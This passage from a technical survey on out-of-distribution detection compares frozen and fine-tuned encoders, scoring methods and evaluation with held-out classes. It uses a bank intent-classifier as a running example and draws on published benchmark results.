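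Masking can be severe in a strong encoder. Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with their captions. They applied several scores to the same frozen features from its largest version, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data:

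| Score on the frozen features | Needs labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance to k-means clusters | No | 0.728 |
| Distance to the single nearest neighbour | No | 0.876 |
| Class-conditional Mahalanobis distance | Yes | 0.731 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | Yes | 0.963 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance on a trained linear head | Yes | 0.973 |

Subtracting the label-free distance from the class-conditional distance, which gives the relative distance, raised CLIP's AUROC from 0.731 to 0.963 without fine-tuning. A builder who had tried only the class-conditional distance might have concluded that CLIP needed fine-tuning. The same subtraction did little or nothing for Li and colleagues' vision transformers on ImageNet-OOD. Those models had been trained on ImageNet's labels, so the result fits Janiak and colleagues' finding that the relative distance helps most with encoders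 that were not trained on those labels.

### The same encoder, frozen and fine-tuned

The most direct test of what fine-tuning adds is to compare the same encoder before and after. Uppaal and colleagues did this with RoBERTa on nine pairs of ID and OOD datasets. They fine-tuned all its layers in three ways, each for ten epochs (passes through the training data). The first used cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers. The second continued RoBERTa's pretraining on the ID texts, training it to predict hidden words, before using cross-entropy. The third added a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of texts with the same label and pushes the others apart. They then applied the class-conditional Mahalanobis and kNN scores to both the frozen and fine-tuned encoders.

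The pairs cover three kinds of change:

- **A new domain.** The ID texts are posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of discussions on twenty topics. In one of seven such tests, the OOD texts come from RTE, a set of sentence pairs drawn from news and Wikipedia.
- **A new background.** Both datasets contain film reviews labelled as positive or negative, but the ID reviews come from IMDB and the OOD ones from SST-2.
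- **New classes in the same domain.** Uppaal and colleagues divided the topics of NewsCategory, a collection of HuffPost news items, into ID and OOD classes.

| Test | Measure | Frozen | Cross-entropy | Continued pretraining first | Supervised contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups vs RTE | Mahalanobis FPR95 | 0.0% | 28.5% | 35.2% | 24.8% |
| IMDB vs SST-2 | Mahalanobis FPR95 | 0.4% | 61.8% | 68.3% | 80.0% |
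| NewsCategory, new classes | Mahalanobis AUROC | 0.550 | 0.877 | 0.876 | 0.877 |
| NewsCategory, new classes | kNN AUROC | 0.816 | 0.925 | 0.918 | 0.925 |
| NewsCategory, new classes | kNN FPR95 | 84.5% | 46.5% | 51.3% | 46.5% |

The cross-entropy and supervised contrastive rows for NewsCategory are identical on every measure in the published table, probably because of a copying error. The appendix gives separate results for cross-entropy after ten epochs, with an AUROC of 0.924 for kNN and 0.887 for Mahalanobis, so the conclusion does not change.

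Frozen RoBERTa was almost perfect at detecting a new domain. With the Mahalanobis score, its FPR95 was 0% in six of the seven tests with 20 Newsgroups and 1.2% in the other, while the FPR95 of the three fine-tuned versions ranged from 8.7% to 35.2%. Fine-tuning doesn't always do so much harm. A different contrastive method, from Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), had an FPR95 of 0.5% on CLINC150, but 38.3% on NewsCategory.

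These tests may be easier than a real change of domain. A newsgroup post looks very different from a sentence pair, and an IMDB review is usually much longer than an SST-2 review, so the frozen detector could be responding partly to length and format. The detector may not need to reject the SST-2 reviews, since they have the same two labels as the IMDB reviews.

With new classes in the same domain, the result reverses. Fine-tuning raised kNN AUROC from 0.816 to 0.925, although the detector still accepted nearly half of the new-class items at the usual threshold. On the frozen features, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.550, little better than chance, while kNN scored 0.816. The features therefore contained much of the difference between known and new classes, but Mahalanobis distance didn't pick it up. The comparison can't show whether the remaining gap to 0.925 came from information that the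 frozen features lacked, because Uppaal and colleagues did not train an oracle on them.

### Why fine-tuning helped in one case and hurt in the other

Uppaal and colleagues measured the angles between feature vectors. In frozen RoBERTa, the average features of any two newsgroup topics were 1.5° apart, while a typical post was 4.3° from the average of its own topic. The topics were therefore almost completely mixed in a single tight cluster. After one epoch of fine-tuning with cross-entropy, the topic averages were 91° apart and a typical post was 19.6° from the average of its own topic.

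Having all in-distribution texts in a single tight cluster helps detect a new domain, because texts from elsewhere form a separate cluster. Fine-tuning splits the in-distribution cluster into one per topic, and texts from another domain fall between the topics they most resemble, which makes distance less reliable for detecting them. Detection of new domains and backgrounds generally got worse as training continued, even as classification improved.

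New classes from the same domain start out inside the single cluster. On NewsCategory, Uppaal and colleagues found that OOD items in the frozen encoder were on average only 0.14° further from their nearest class average than ID items were. One epoch of fine-tuning increased the difference to 12.2° with cross-entropy and 7.5° with the supervised contrastive loss. As in the one-feature example, the known classes moved apart relative to their spread, and enough new items stayed outside them.

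The kNN results are consistent with this account. Detection with a fine-tuned encoder deteriorated once k exceeded the size of a class (400 to 600 posts), but it stayed strong with the frozen encoder, whose features don't form separate class clusters.

The bank's frozen RoBERTa would therefore probably flag the question about sports teams as out-of-distribution, but it could easily accept a request for a banking service the bank does not offer. But a stronger frozen encoder may separate new intents better, as larger language models did in Barkley and colleagues' tests on CLINC150.

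### What share of the result was already there?

One way to measure the benefit of fine-tuning is to calculate how much of the final performance the frozen features already provide. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, did this for detectors of AI-generated text. On text from generators outside its training data, a linear classifier on frozen features had an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.831 for a fully fine-tuned encoder. Chance is 0.5, so the frozen features provided 0.252/0.331, or 76%, of the fine-tuned encoder's performance above chance.

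Smirnov then split the fine-tuned detector into a part inherited from the pretrained encoder and a part added by fine-tuning. On new generators, the inherited part reached an AUROC of about 0.72 to 0.86, and the added part only 0.55 to 0.60. The inherited part mostly tracks how predictable a text is. That works on new generators, but it also leads the detector to flag formal human writing, which is predictable too. At its default threshold, one detector flagged 70% of formal essays by native English-speaking students. A detector with a good AUROC on frozen features can therefore still make errors that fall mostly on one group, so the bank should check which supported questions its detector rejects as well as how many.

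The 76% does not carry over to OOD detection because it comes from a test of OOD generalisation. Smirnov's detectors learned from labelled examples of both human and AI text, and the new generators produced more AI text, a class the detectors already knew. An OOD detector usually has no examples of what it must reject, so it can't learn which features matter by comparing in-distribution and OOD inputs.

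The same calculation can still be useful if the builder states which score they used. In Uppaal and colleagues' NewsCategory test, the frozen encoder achieved 74% of the fine-tuned encoder's above-chance performance with kNN but only 13% with Mahalanobis distance, and the lower figure is due more to the score than to the encoder.

### Accuracy as a proxy

A builder with labels but no OOD examples can measure how well the features separate the known classes. Adaloglou and colleagues tested whether this predicts how well the features detect OOD inputs, using 25 pretrained image encoders without fine-tuning them on the ID data. They measured accuracy by classifying each test image from its 20 nearest training images, and detection by using the similarity to the single nearest training image, which requires no labels. Across the CLIP models, a linear fit of AUROC to accuracy had an R² of at least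 0.92 on each of four benchmarks.

The bank could run the same check by measuring how often a question's 20 nearest neighbours predict the right intent. This takes little compute and is a reasonable way to choose among frozen encoders of the same family. An encoder that places a mortgage question far from a savings question has probably learned distinctions that will also help with an intent it has not seen.

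The relationship is weaker when the encoders have less in common. For encoders pretrained on ImageNet and tested on CIFAR, Adaloglou and colleagues found an R² of 0.82, against 0.95 for CLIP. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found a nearly linear relationship at low and medium accuracy, but much more scatter on ImageNet-OOD above about 75% accuracy. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) found the relationship in vision-language classifiers but not in object detectors.

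The way a model was trained can also break the link between accuracy and detection. The idea that better classifiers are better at detecting new classes goes back at least to *Open-Set Recognition* (2021), which reported a strong correlation across several architectures. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, an image classifier, that differed only in the method used to train them on ImageNet. Up to the original version's accuracy of 76.2%, more accurate models tended to be better at detection, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). Some of the training methods that raised accuracy also compressed the features and made ID and OOD inputs overlap more. Scores based on the classifier's output worsened most, while scores based on distances among features were fairly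 stable.

Part of the correlation may come from misclassified ID inputs rather than from new classes. *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024) found that many detectors cannot separate OOD inputs from ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong. A more accurate classifier makes fewer such mistakes, so its AUROC can rise even if it handles new classes no better.

Accuracy is least useful for deciding whether to fine-tune, or for how long. In Uppaal and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning gave much better accuracy than a linear head on the frozen features, but it made new domains harder to detect. *Unleashing Mask* (2023) reports a similar result for image classifiers. Accuracy and detection were correlated across different models, but within a single training run, detection was best partway through, before accuracy peaked.

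### Holding out known classes

A better test is to treat some of the known classes as unknown. The bank could set aside 15 of its 150 intents at random, fit the detector to the other 135, and measure how well it separates new questions about the 135 from questions about the 15. It would then repeat this with other random choices, since one group of intents may be unusually easy or hard. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues ran one such split when they withheld 27 intents from BANKING77.

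With a frozen encoder, each split takes very little work because the features stay the same and only the means, covariance and threshold change. To test a fine-tuned encoder, the builder has to remove the held-out intents before fine-tuning and train again for every split. Otherwise the encoder will have learned to recognise the held-out intents, and the test will overstate how well it detects unknown ones.

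In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a full procedure for choosing a detector's settings. On CIFAR-10, they held out one to five of the ten classes, with ten random choices for each number, and so trained 50 networks. They chose the settings that worked best on average over the splits, then applied them to the original network, trained on all the classes. The number of held-out classes made little difference. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, kNN's average AUROC stayed between 0.875 and 0.884 as the number rose from 10 to 40.

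They compared the results with those of detectors tuned on real OOD images, which the OpenOOD benchmark supplies for tuning. For kNN, which has one setting, AUROC on near-OOD data differed by at most 0.004 on all four ID datasets. A detector with seven settings lost up to 0.034 on far-OOD data, though it sometimes gained on near-OOD data. So held-out classes are a reasonable substitute for real outliers when a detector has few settings.

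Held-out classes are also safer than obviously artificial outliers for choosing settings. When Mondal and colleagues used images of random noise to choose k for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, AUROC on photographs of plants and animals was 0.638. Choosing k with held-out classes gave 0.860. Noise is so unlike real photographs that a setting can work well on it and badly on more realistic images.

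The choice of classes affects how difficult the test is. NewsCategory has classes called "Arts" and "Arts & Culture", and if one is known, a detector that fails to treat the other as new has not really made a mistake. Uppaal and colleagues therefore kept classes with similar meanings on the same side of their split. The bank should do the same with intents that overlap. If it has no labels, it could hold out clusters of similar questions, but clusters found in the frozen features are already separate in those features, so the test would be too easy.

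Held-out classes also let the builder compare layers and scores, which is worth doing before changing the encoder. Even a small change can matter. When Uppaal and colleagues took features from their cross-entropy model one layer later, FPR95 on RTE rose from 28.5% to 37.3%. But the best of many combinations will look good partly by luck, so the builder should choose with some held-out classes and report the result on others. Zhang and colleagues follow this rule in OpenOOD v1.5, where the OOD classes used for tuning never appear in the test.

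If every score does badly, the builder can train a linear classifier to separate the held-out intents from the rest, as in Li and colleagues' oracle, and test it on new questions. If the classifier succeeds, the features contain the difference but the scores miss it, and another score or a modest change to the encoder may be enough. If it fails despite plenty of training examples, the features probably lack the difference, and the builder needs a stronger frozen encoder or fine-tuning.

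Held-out intents are all near-OOD, though, so this test alone is biased towards fine-tuning. Someone who tested RoBERTa only on new NewsCategory classes would have chosen to fine-tune it, without learning that fine-tuning can ruin the detection of other domains. The bank should therefore also run some clearly unrelated text through both versions of its detector. Such text is easy to find, and collecting it doesn't require knowing all 150 intents, as collecting a realistic near-OOD set does.

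## Fine-tuning on labelled in-distribution data

If tests on held-out intents show that the frozen features are not good enough, and the bank has labels, the usual next step is to train the whole encoder to classify the supported intents. This training uses no unsupported questions, so any improvement in detection depends on whether the distinctions that separate the supported intents from each other also separate them from new ones.

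### What the training loss does to the features

Let z be the features of a question, w_c the head's weight vector for intent c, and p_c the softmax probability of that intent. If the true intent is y, the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, and the direction in which moving z reduces the loss fastest is

w_y − Σ_c p_c w_c

With only two intents, this equals (1 − p_y)(w_y − w_other), so a question with p_y = 0.5 is pushed 50 times as hard as one with p_y = 0.99. Training moves all questions with the same intent towards the same weight vector, which bunches them together, and moves the weight vectors of different intents apart.

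Once an input is classified correctly, making its feature vector longer reduces the cross-entropy loss further, and the gradient never quite reaches zero. Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024), in the benchmark study *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, give this as the reason to ignore feature length in encoders trained with cross-entropy. With a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, scaling all features to length 1 raised a kNN detector's average AUROC on new classes from 0.678 to 0.720.

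The supervised contrastive loss compares examples with each other and needs no head. For example i in a training batch, it is

L_i = −(1/|P_i|) Σ_{p in P_i} log [ exp(u_i·u_p/τ) / Σ_{a≠i} exp(u_i·u_a/τ) ]

where u is a feature vector scaled to length 1, P_i contains the other examples in the batch with the same label, and τ is a temperature. The numerator rewards similarity to examples with the same label, and the denominator penalises similarity to everything else. Longer vectors can't reduce this loss, because the scaling removes their length.

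If the K classes are equally common and training goes on long enough, both losses tend towards the same arrangement, in which each class shrinks towards a point and the class averages spread out until the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K − 1). For 20 classes that angle is 93°, close to the 91° between newsgroup topics in fine-tuned RoBERTa. For the bank's 150 intents it would be 90.4°.

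Suppose a customer asks about a mortgage, which the bank does not support, and the encoder responds equally to the parts of the question about loans and about savings. The question's features then lie midway between those two intents, about 45° from each. If supported questions stay within about 20° of their own intent's average, the mortgage question falls outside both groups, and a distance score will flag it. But if the encoder has learned to rely on the word "loan" alone, the question's features will lie among those of the loan questions.

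### Training the encoder and refitting the detector

The procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside some supported questions for the threshold.
2. Attach a new head with one output per intent to the pretrained encoder, and train all the weights together on the remaining questions.
3. Run the training questions through the new encoder and store the layer immediately before the output.
4. Refit the score to these features. Means, covariances and stored neighbours from the frozen encoder are useless now, because the same question has a different vector.
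5. Set the threshold on the questions from step 1.

Step 5 matters more than it did for the frozen encoder, and it now matters for kNN scores as well as Mahalanobis scores. Fine-tuning has moved these training questions close to their own intents, so their distances are probably smaller than those of new supported questions.

A builder can start with the settings that Cappio Borlino and colleagues used. They trained for 25 epochs, raising the learning rate to 0.0001 over the first five and then lowering it gradually. For ImageNet, the peak rate was a tenth of that. Fort and colleagues got better features when they fine-tuned without data augmentation, the random changes to training images that developers often add to improve accuracy. Contrastive training usually adds a small network called a projector after the encoder, which the builder should discard, using the encoder's output as the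 features. In a preliminary test with frozen encoders, Cappio Borlino and colleagues found that detection was better without the projector.

Little evidence favours the contrastive loss over cross-entropy. With fine-tuned RoBERTa, the two losses worked about equally well for detecting new classes. When Cappio Borlino and colleagues compared encoders trained on ImageNet and then frozen, cross-entropy did better on new classes, with an AUROC of 0.720 against 0.592 for supervised contrastive training.

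### The results that made fine-tuning standard

The best-known argument for fine-tuning comes from Fort and colleagues in 2021. They fine-tuned all the weights of pretrained image encoders on CIFAR-100 or CIFAR-10 and used the other dataset as near-OOD data. The encoders had been pretrained on large datasets, mostly ImageNet-21k, which is labelled and has about 21,000 classes. The encoders tested included ViT, a vision transformer; R50+ViT, which puts a small convolutional network in front of a vision transformer; BiT, a purely convolutional network; MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention; and DINO, a ViT pretrained without labels.

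| Fine-tuned encoder | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, MSP | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, small | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% | 95.5% |
| BiT, large | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% | 94.6% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 95.3% | 90.2% | 97.9% |
| ViT | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% | 98.4% |
| R50+ViT | 91.7% | 96.2% | 92.1% | 98.5% |
| ViT, stopped early | 88.7% | 93.1% | 88.8% | – |
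| DINO | 89.0% | 88.8% | 81.3% | – |

The last three columns are AUROC. The best of these results is much higher than the earlier 85% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, but the 85% came from a model that combined a classifier with a density estimate, not from the same ViT left frozen. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Fort and colleagues did compare the same encoder with and without fine-tuning when they added a few example outliers, and fine-tuning gave better results there too.

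The table also shows that pretraining and fine-tuning are not enough by themselves. The small BiT scored below the earlier 85%. The large BiT was slightly more accurate than the ViT but 5.4 points worse at detection. Fort and colleagues suggest that architecture may explain this gap, though MLP-Mixer's result shows that an encoder can do well without attention.

Labels in pretraining also seem to help. Fort and colleagues stopped fine-tuning one ViT early so that its accuracy roughly matched DINO's, and it still scored 4.3 points higher on detection. The fully fine-tuned ViT detected better than the one stopped early, whereas more fine-tuning tended to make new domains harder for RoBERTa to detect.

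Even the best of these detectors made many errors at a strict threshold. When the R50+ViT detector flagged 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it also rejected 18.7% of CIFAR-100 images with Mahalanobis distance and 37.7% with MSP. Many of the missed images were cars and trucks whose embeddings were close to those of CIFAR-100's buses, streetcars and pickup trucks. A few were mislabelled, such as a fox that CIFAR-10 labels as a cat. On the far-OOD test with house numbers, AUROC was 97.8%, slightly below the roughly 99% reached by the best earlier methods.

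Fort and colleagues also tested their approach on DNA. The ID data were sequences of 250 base pairs from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the OOD data came from 60 classes discovered after 2016. The problem is realistic because 60–80% of the sequences in a real sample can come from unknown classes. They pretrained a transformer to predict hidden letters in the sequences, then fine-tuned it to classify the ten ID classes. Compared with an earlier convolutional network, the transformer raised AUROC from 64.75% to 77.49% with Mahalanobis distance and from 65.84% to 73.53% with MSP.

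That comparison is even weaker evidence about the effect of fine-tuning alone, because the architecture, pretraining and fine-tuning all changed together. Fort and colleagues also used 60 other unknown classes, discovered between 2011 and 2016, to choose the best version of their model. The detector was still far from reliable. With the Mahalanobis score, it had to reject 68% of sequences from known bacteria to catch 95% of those from new bacteria.

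### How close frozen encoders have come

In 2026, Barkley and colleagues tested whether near-OOD detection still needs fine-tuning. They ran both CIFAR tests with a frozen DINOv3-L and no class labels. The table lists their AUROC figures beside those of the fine-tuned ViTs.

| Detector | Uses labels | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ViT, Mahalanobis | Yes | 95.5% | 98.4% |
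| Fine-tuned R50+ViT, Mahalanobis | Yes | 96.2% | 98.5% |
| Frozen DINOv3-L, ReSCOPED | No | 94.3% | 96.9% |
| Frozen DINOv3-L, Mahalanobis | No | – | 97.0% |
| Frozen ViT, Mahalanobis | No | – | 86.9% |

The fine-tuned encoders are ahead by 1.2 to 1.9 points in one direction and by about 1.5 in the other. These gaps look small partly because all the scores are close to 100%. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the frozen DINOv3-L ranks an OOD image as more normal than an ID image in 3.0% of pairs. The fine-tuned ViTs make this error half as often, in about 1.5% of pairs.

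The detectors in this comparison differ in more than fine-tuning. DINOv3-L is a newer encoder with different pretraining data and more than three times as many parameters as the ViT. The fine-tuned detectors also use labels twice, to train the encoder and to fit a separate mean for each class. Labels may account for much of the remaining gap. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the frozen CLIP model that Adaloglou and colleagues tested matched the best fine-tuned ViT, reaching 96.3% with relative Mahalanobis distance, which needs labels but no fine-tuning.

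The frozen ViT in the last row most closely matches the one that Fort and colleagues fine-tuned. It trails by 11.5 points, although it too lacks labels. Fine-tuning was therefore probably good advice for 2021 encoders. Since then, better pretraining has achieved much of the same improvement on these two tests.

Results on CIFAR may also overstate how well frozen encoders perform on other data. CIFAR's classes are everyday animals, vehicles and household objects, which any large collection of photographs will contain. The intents behind bank customers' queries, or the parts in a factory, may be much rarer in the encoder's pretraining data.

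### Where training on the task still wins

Cappio Borlino and colleagues fine-tuned the same encoder that they tested frozen, and covered a wider range of tasks. For most of their tests, they divided the classes of a single dataset into ID and OOD halves, so a detector could not separate them by differences in camera or image style. The five datasets covered textures, aerial photographs, scenes, car models, and common objects drawn or photographed in six styles. They repeated every split three times with different random classes.

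They also ran two kinds of test with a change of style. In the first, the detector learned the known classes from some styles, then had to recognise those classes and reject new ones in another style, such as clip art. The second used all of ImageNet as ID data and took the OOD images from four separate datasets. The table gives their results for DINOv2.

| Test | Measure | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
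| New classes, same dataset and style | AUROC | 0.798 | 0.886 |
| New classes, known ones learned from five other styles | AUROC | 0.713 | 0.748 |
| New classes, known ones learned from five other styles | FPR95 | 80.8% | 83.2% |
| ImageNet vs four other datasets | AUROC | 0.925 | 0.904 |
| ImageNet vs four other datasets | FPR95 | 31.6% | 41.6% |

The first three rows use nearest-neighbour distance, and the last two use whichever score worked best for each encoder.

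Fine-tuned encoders clearly did better than frozen ones when the new classes came from the same dataset and style as the known ones. This is probably because these tasks depend on details that general pretraining does not emphasise much. To tell 98 known car models apart, the encoder has to use lights, grilles and body shapes, and the same details distinguish the 98 new models. The bank's task is similar because a new request may differ from a supported one by only a few words.

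Fine-tuning also made the choice of pretrained encoder less important. Among frozen encoders, pretraining on a larger dataset instead of ImageNet changed the best AUROC by up to 0.1, but after fine-tuning the difference was below 0.06. Someone limited to a small or old encoder therefore has more to gain from fine-tuning.

When the style changed, fine-tuning improved AUROC but slightly worsened FPR95. AUROC rose because fine-tuning moved the typical scores of known and new classes further apart. But it also placed some new classes closer to known ones than they had been in the frozen encoder, so the two groups now covered similar ranges of scores. Accepting 95% of the images from known classes therefore required a looser threshold, which let through slightly more images from new classes.

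A frozen CLIP model that compared each image with the names of the known classes did better on this test than either version of DINOv2, reaching an AUROC of 0.817. It used no training images, so it could not overfit to their style. The same method did poorly on textures, aerial photographs and car models, whose names give CLIP less information about how they look.

On ImageNet, the frozen encoder did better on both measures. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with a smaller DINOv2 model and the same four OOD datasets. The frozen encoder with a kNN score had an average FPR95 of 29.3%, and fine-tuning it on ImageNet made detection worse on three of the four datasets.

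Zhao and colleagues blame the number of classes, since the boundaries between a thousand classes are complicated and hard to learn without damaging the general features. They may be right, but the ImageNet tests also use different OOD images, which come from other datasets and are often easy for a frozen encoder to tell apart. Janiak and colleagues found that relative Mahalanobis distance sometimes lets frozen encoders match their fine-tuned counterparts. This held even on NINCO, a near-OOD set, for EVA02 and ViT, two encoders pretrained on ImageNet-21k. ImageNet-21k contains most of ImageNet's classes, so these encoders had already learned to distinguish them.

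These results suggest that the benefit of fine-tuning depends on how well the pretrained encoder already separates the ID classes, as well as on whether the OOD inputs are near or far. Fine-tuning can add the most when the distinctions between classes are specialised and future inputs will resemble the training data, and the least when the encoder already separates the classes well.

Fine-tuning also requires more training. Cappio Borlino and colleagues needed 48 training runs for each fine-tuned method in their main comparison, but used a single frozen encoder for every test. The bank would similarly have to retrain its encoder whenever it added an intent and wanted the encoder to learn it.

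### The training recipe changes which detector works

Fine-tuning the same encoder on the same labels can produce very different detectors, depending on the details of training. Krumpl and colleagues found this in January 2026 when they compared 56 versions of ResNet-50. Some had learned from images altered to fool the network, some from heavily augmented images, and some from contrastive training with a classifier added afterwards. Others used longer training schedules and combinations of techniques that developers now use to raise accuracy. The study compares only ways of training on ImageNet, so it can't show whether fine-tuning works better than freezing the encoder.

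Krumpl and colleagues found that the kind of OOD data, which ranged from new classes similar to ImageNet's to synthetic images, explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of training recipe and detector explained another 21%, far more than either did alone. When they left out near-OOD data, on which every detector struggled, the combination's share rose to 33%. A detector that works well on one model may therefore be a poor choice for the same architecture trained another way.

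SCALE, which rescales the network's activations before computing an energy score, had the best average rank over all 56 models. But SCALE and two similar methods, ASH and ReAct, got their best or nearly their best results with the original 2015-style training recipe, which researchers usually use when developing detectors. Newer recipes change the activation patterns that these methods rely on. GRAM, which compares statistics from many layers with those of the training data, had the second-best rank and lost only 1.7 points on average relative to the original recipe.

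Scores also differ in how well they separate known images that the classifier gets wrong from OOD images. MSP separated correctly classified images from OOD images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but the figure was only 67.7% for misclassified images. The corresponding figures were 89.1% and 84.0% for kNN, and both were 89.7% for GRAM. With MSP, the bank's assistant would therefore tend to reject supported questions that are hard to classify, which may be acceptable if it would have answered them wrongly.

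For models trained with strong regularisation, Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as kNN, relative Mahalanobis distance or GRAM. The bank should choose its score after fine-tuning, using held-out intents, because fine-tuning may change which score works best. Krumpl and colleagues tuned the detectors' settings with some OOD examples, so the methods with several settings may do worse for a builder who has no such examples.

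Mixup, one of the recipes that compressed the features in Krumpl and colleagues' study, blends pairs of training images and blends their labels to match, which often improves accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2, ordinary Mixup made the feature vectors longer and detection worse. They changed it to blend images less strongly in classes the model already recognised well, and added a penalty that stopped the features from growing. Together, these changes lowered average FPR95 from the frozen encoder's 29.3% to 23.9%, but without the penalty it was 30.4%.

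They also divided ImageNet's classes into groups and gave each group its own copy of the encoder's last block, called an expert. They formed the groups from WordNet, a dictionary of how concepts relate, and adjusted them by the similarity of the classes' average features. A small router sends each image to one expert. Each expert is trained to classify the images in its own group and to put images from other groups into one extra class.

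The experts alone reduced FPR95 to 22.6%, and both changes together reduced it to 17.0%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain from the experts to each having a simpler problem to solve. The extra class may also contribute, because it gives every expert practice at rejecting images from outside its group, which ordinary cross-entropy never does. The 17.0% may be slightly optimistic, because they compared different numbers of groups on the same OOD datasets they used for the reported result. The result still shows that fine-tuning on ImageNet need not harm detection, even for an encoder that ordinary fine-tuning had made worse at it.

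## Keeping pretrained information while fine-tuning

The bank wants to detect both mortgage requests and questions about sport. Fine-tuning usually helps with mortgage requests, but when Uppaal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, it became worse at detecting text from other domains. Several methods limit this damage, but most give up some of the benefit of fine-tuning or add computation.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

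Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, trace the distortion of pretrained features to the start of training. Fine-tuning normally begins with a new head with random weights, which gets most answers wrong. Its errors produce large gradients in the encoder, so the features change before the head has learned anything useful, and they change more for some inputs than for others.

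A linear model shows why. Let the encoder be a matrix E and the head a vector v, so the prediction for an input x is vᵀEx. After one gradient step on the squared error for a training example x with target y, the features of any other input u change by

2η (y − vᵀEx)(xᵀu) v

where η is the learning rate. If u is perpendicular to x, then xᵀu = 0 and its features stay the same. Training thus changes features in the directions that the training data occupy and leaves the others alone, which Kumar and colleagues call feature distortion.

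Suppose an input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has produced the ideal feature, x₁ + x₂, but x₂ is 0 throughout the training data. Training only the head gives it a weight of 2, which is right for every input. If training instead updates both parts in small steps, starting from a head weight of 0, the head weight and the feature's coefficient on x₁ grow together until their product is 2, at about 1.25 and 1.60 respectively. The coefficient on x₂ stays at 1. The model now fits the training data perfectly, but for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it predicts 1.25 instead of 2. Stopping sooner would make this error larger, because the head weight would still be below 1.25.

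Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for two-layer linear networks. Fine-tuning never changes the features in directions outside the training data, so the model can be right there only if the head comes close to the ideal head. A random head starts far from the ideal one, and gradient descent cannot move it that far without also changing the training data's features a lot, which makes the head wrong for the changed features. Some error therefore remains throughout training. On shifted data, a head trained on the frozen encoder does far better than fine-tuning if the pretrained features are nearly perfect. But fine-tuning can correct imperfect features, so it does better on ID data when the pretrained features are imperfect.

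Real networks behaved similarly. Across ten shifts, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs, fine-tuning was more accurate on ID data than a head trained on frozen features (85.1% against 82.9%) but less accurate on shifted data (59.3% against 66.2%). The exceptions were two test sets that closely imitated the training data. Kumar and colleagues propose training the head first, with the encoder frozen, and then fine-tuning everything from there. This gave 85.7% on ID data and 68.9% on shifted data, with about the same computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

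These figures all measure accuracy on known classes, not detection, and the theory doesn't imply that fine-tuning makes detection worse. Fine-tuning might separate ID from OOD inputs if it moves the features of ID inputs and leaves those of OOD inputs unchanged. This difference in movement was much smaller in a real network than in the proof. In one test with animal photographs, the features of ID images moved by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167.

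### What fine-tuning erases in a detector

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, looked for the same mechanism in detection. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, whose film reviews average 19 tokens, and used IMDB reviews, which average 230, as OOD data. At intervals, they tested whether a simple classifier could still predict two general properties of a text from its features, namely its length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As training went on, accuracy on SST-2 rose, while the classifier's accuracy on both properties and the AUROC for detecting IMDB fell.

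That is only a correlation, so Chen and colleagues also tried to preserve the pretrained features to see whether detection recovered. The table gives FPR95 with the class-conditional Mahalanobis score, averaged over four tests with the same classes from a new source and four with new classes from the same dataset. GNOME, in the last row, combines a frozen and a fine-tuned encoder.

| Encoder | Same classes, new source | New classes |
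|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| Fine-tuned, head learning ten times faster | 76.2% | 31.6% |
| Fine-tuned after training the head first | 60.3% | 41.6% |
| GNOME | 36.9% | 36.1% |

Training the head first improved both of Kumar and colleagues' accuracy measures. In detection, it recovered less than half of the performance that fine-tuning had lost on new sources, and it made new classes harder to detect. This is plausible because holding the features in place also limits how far fine-tuning can separate the known classes. A higher learning rate for the head slightly improved detection of both kinds of shift and adds no computation, so it is worth trying.

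### Stopping early, or training only the head

To stop early, the builder saves a copy of the encoder after each epoch, refits the score to that copy's features, and tests the score on held-out intents and unrelated text. This requires only one long training run, plus a pass over the training questions for each saved copy.

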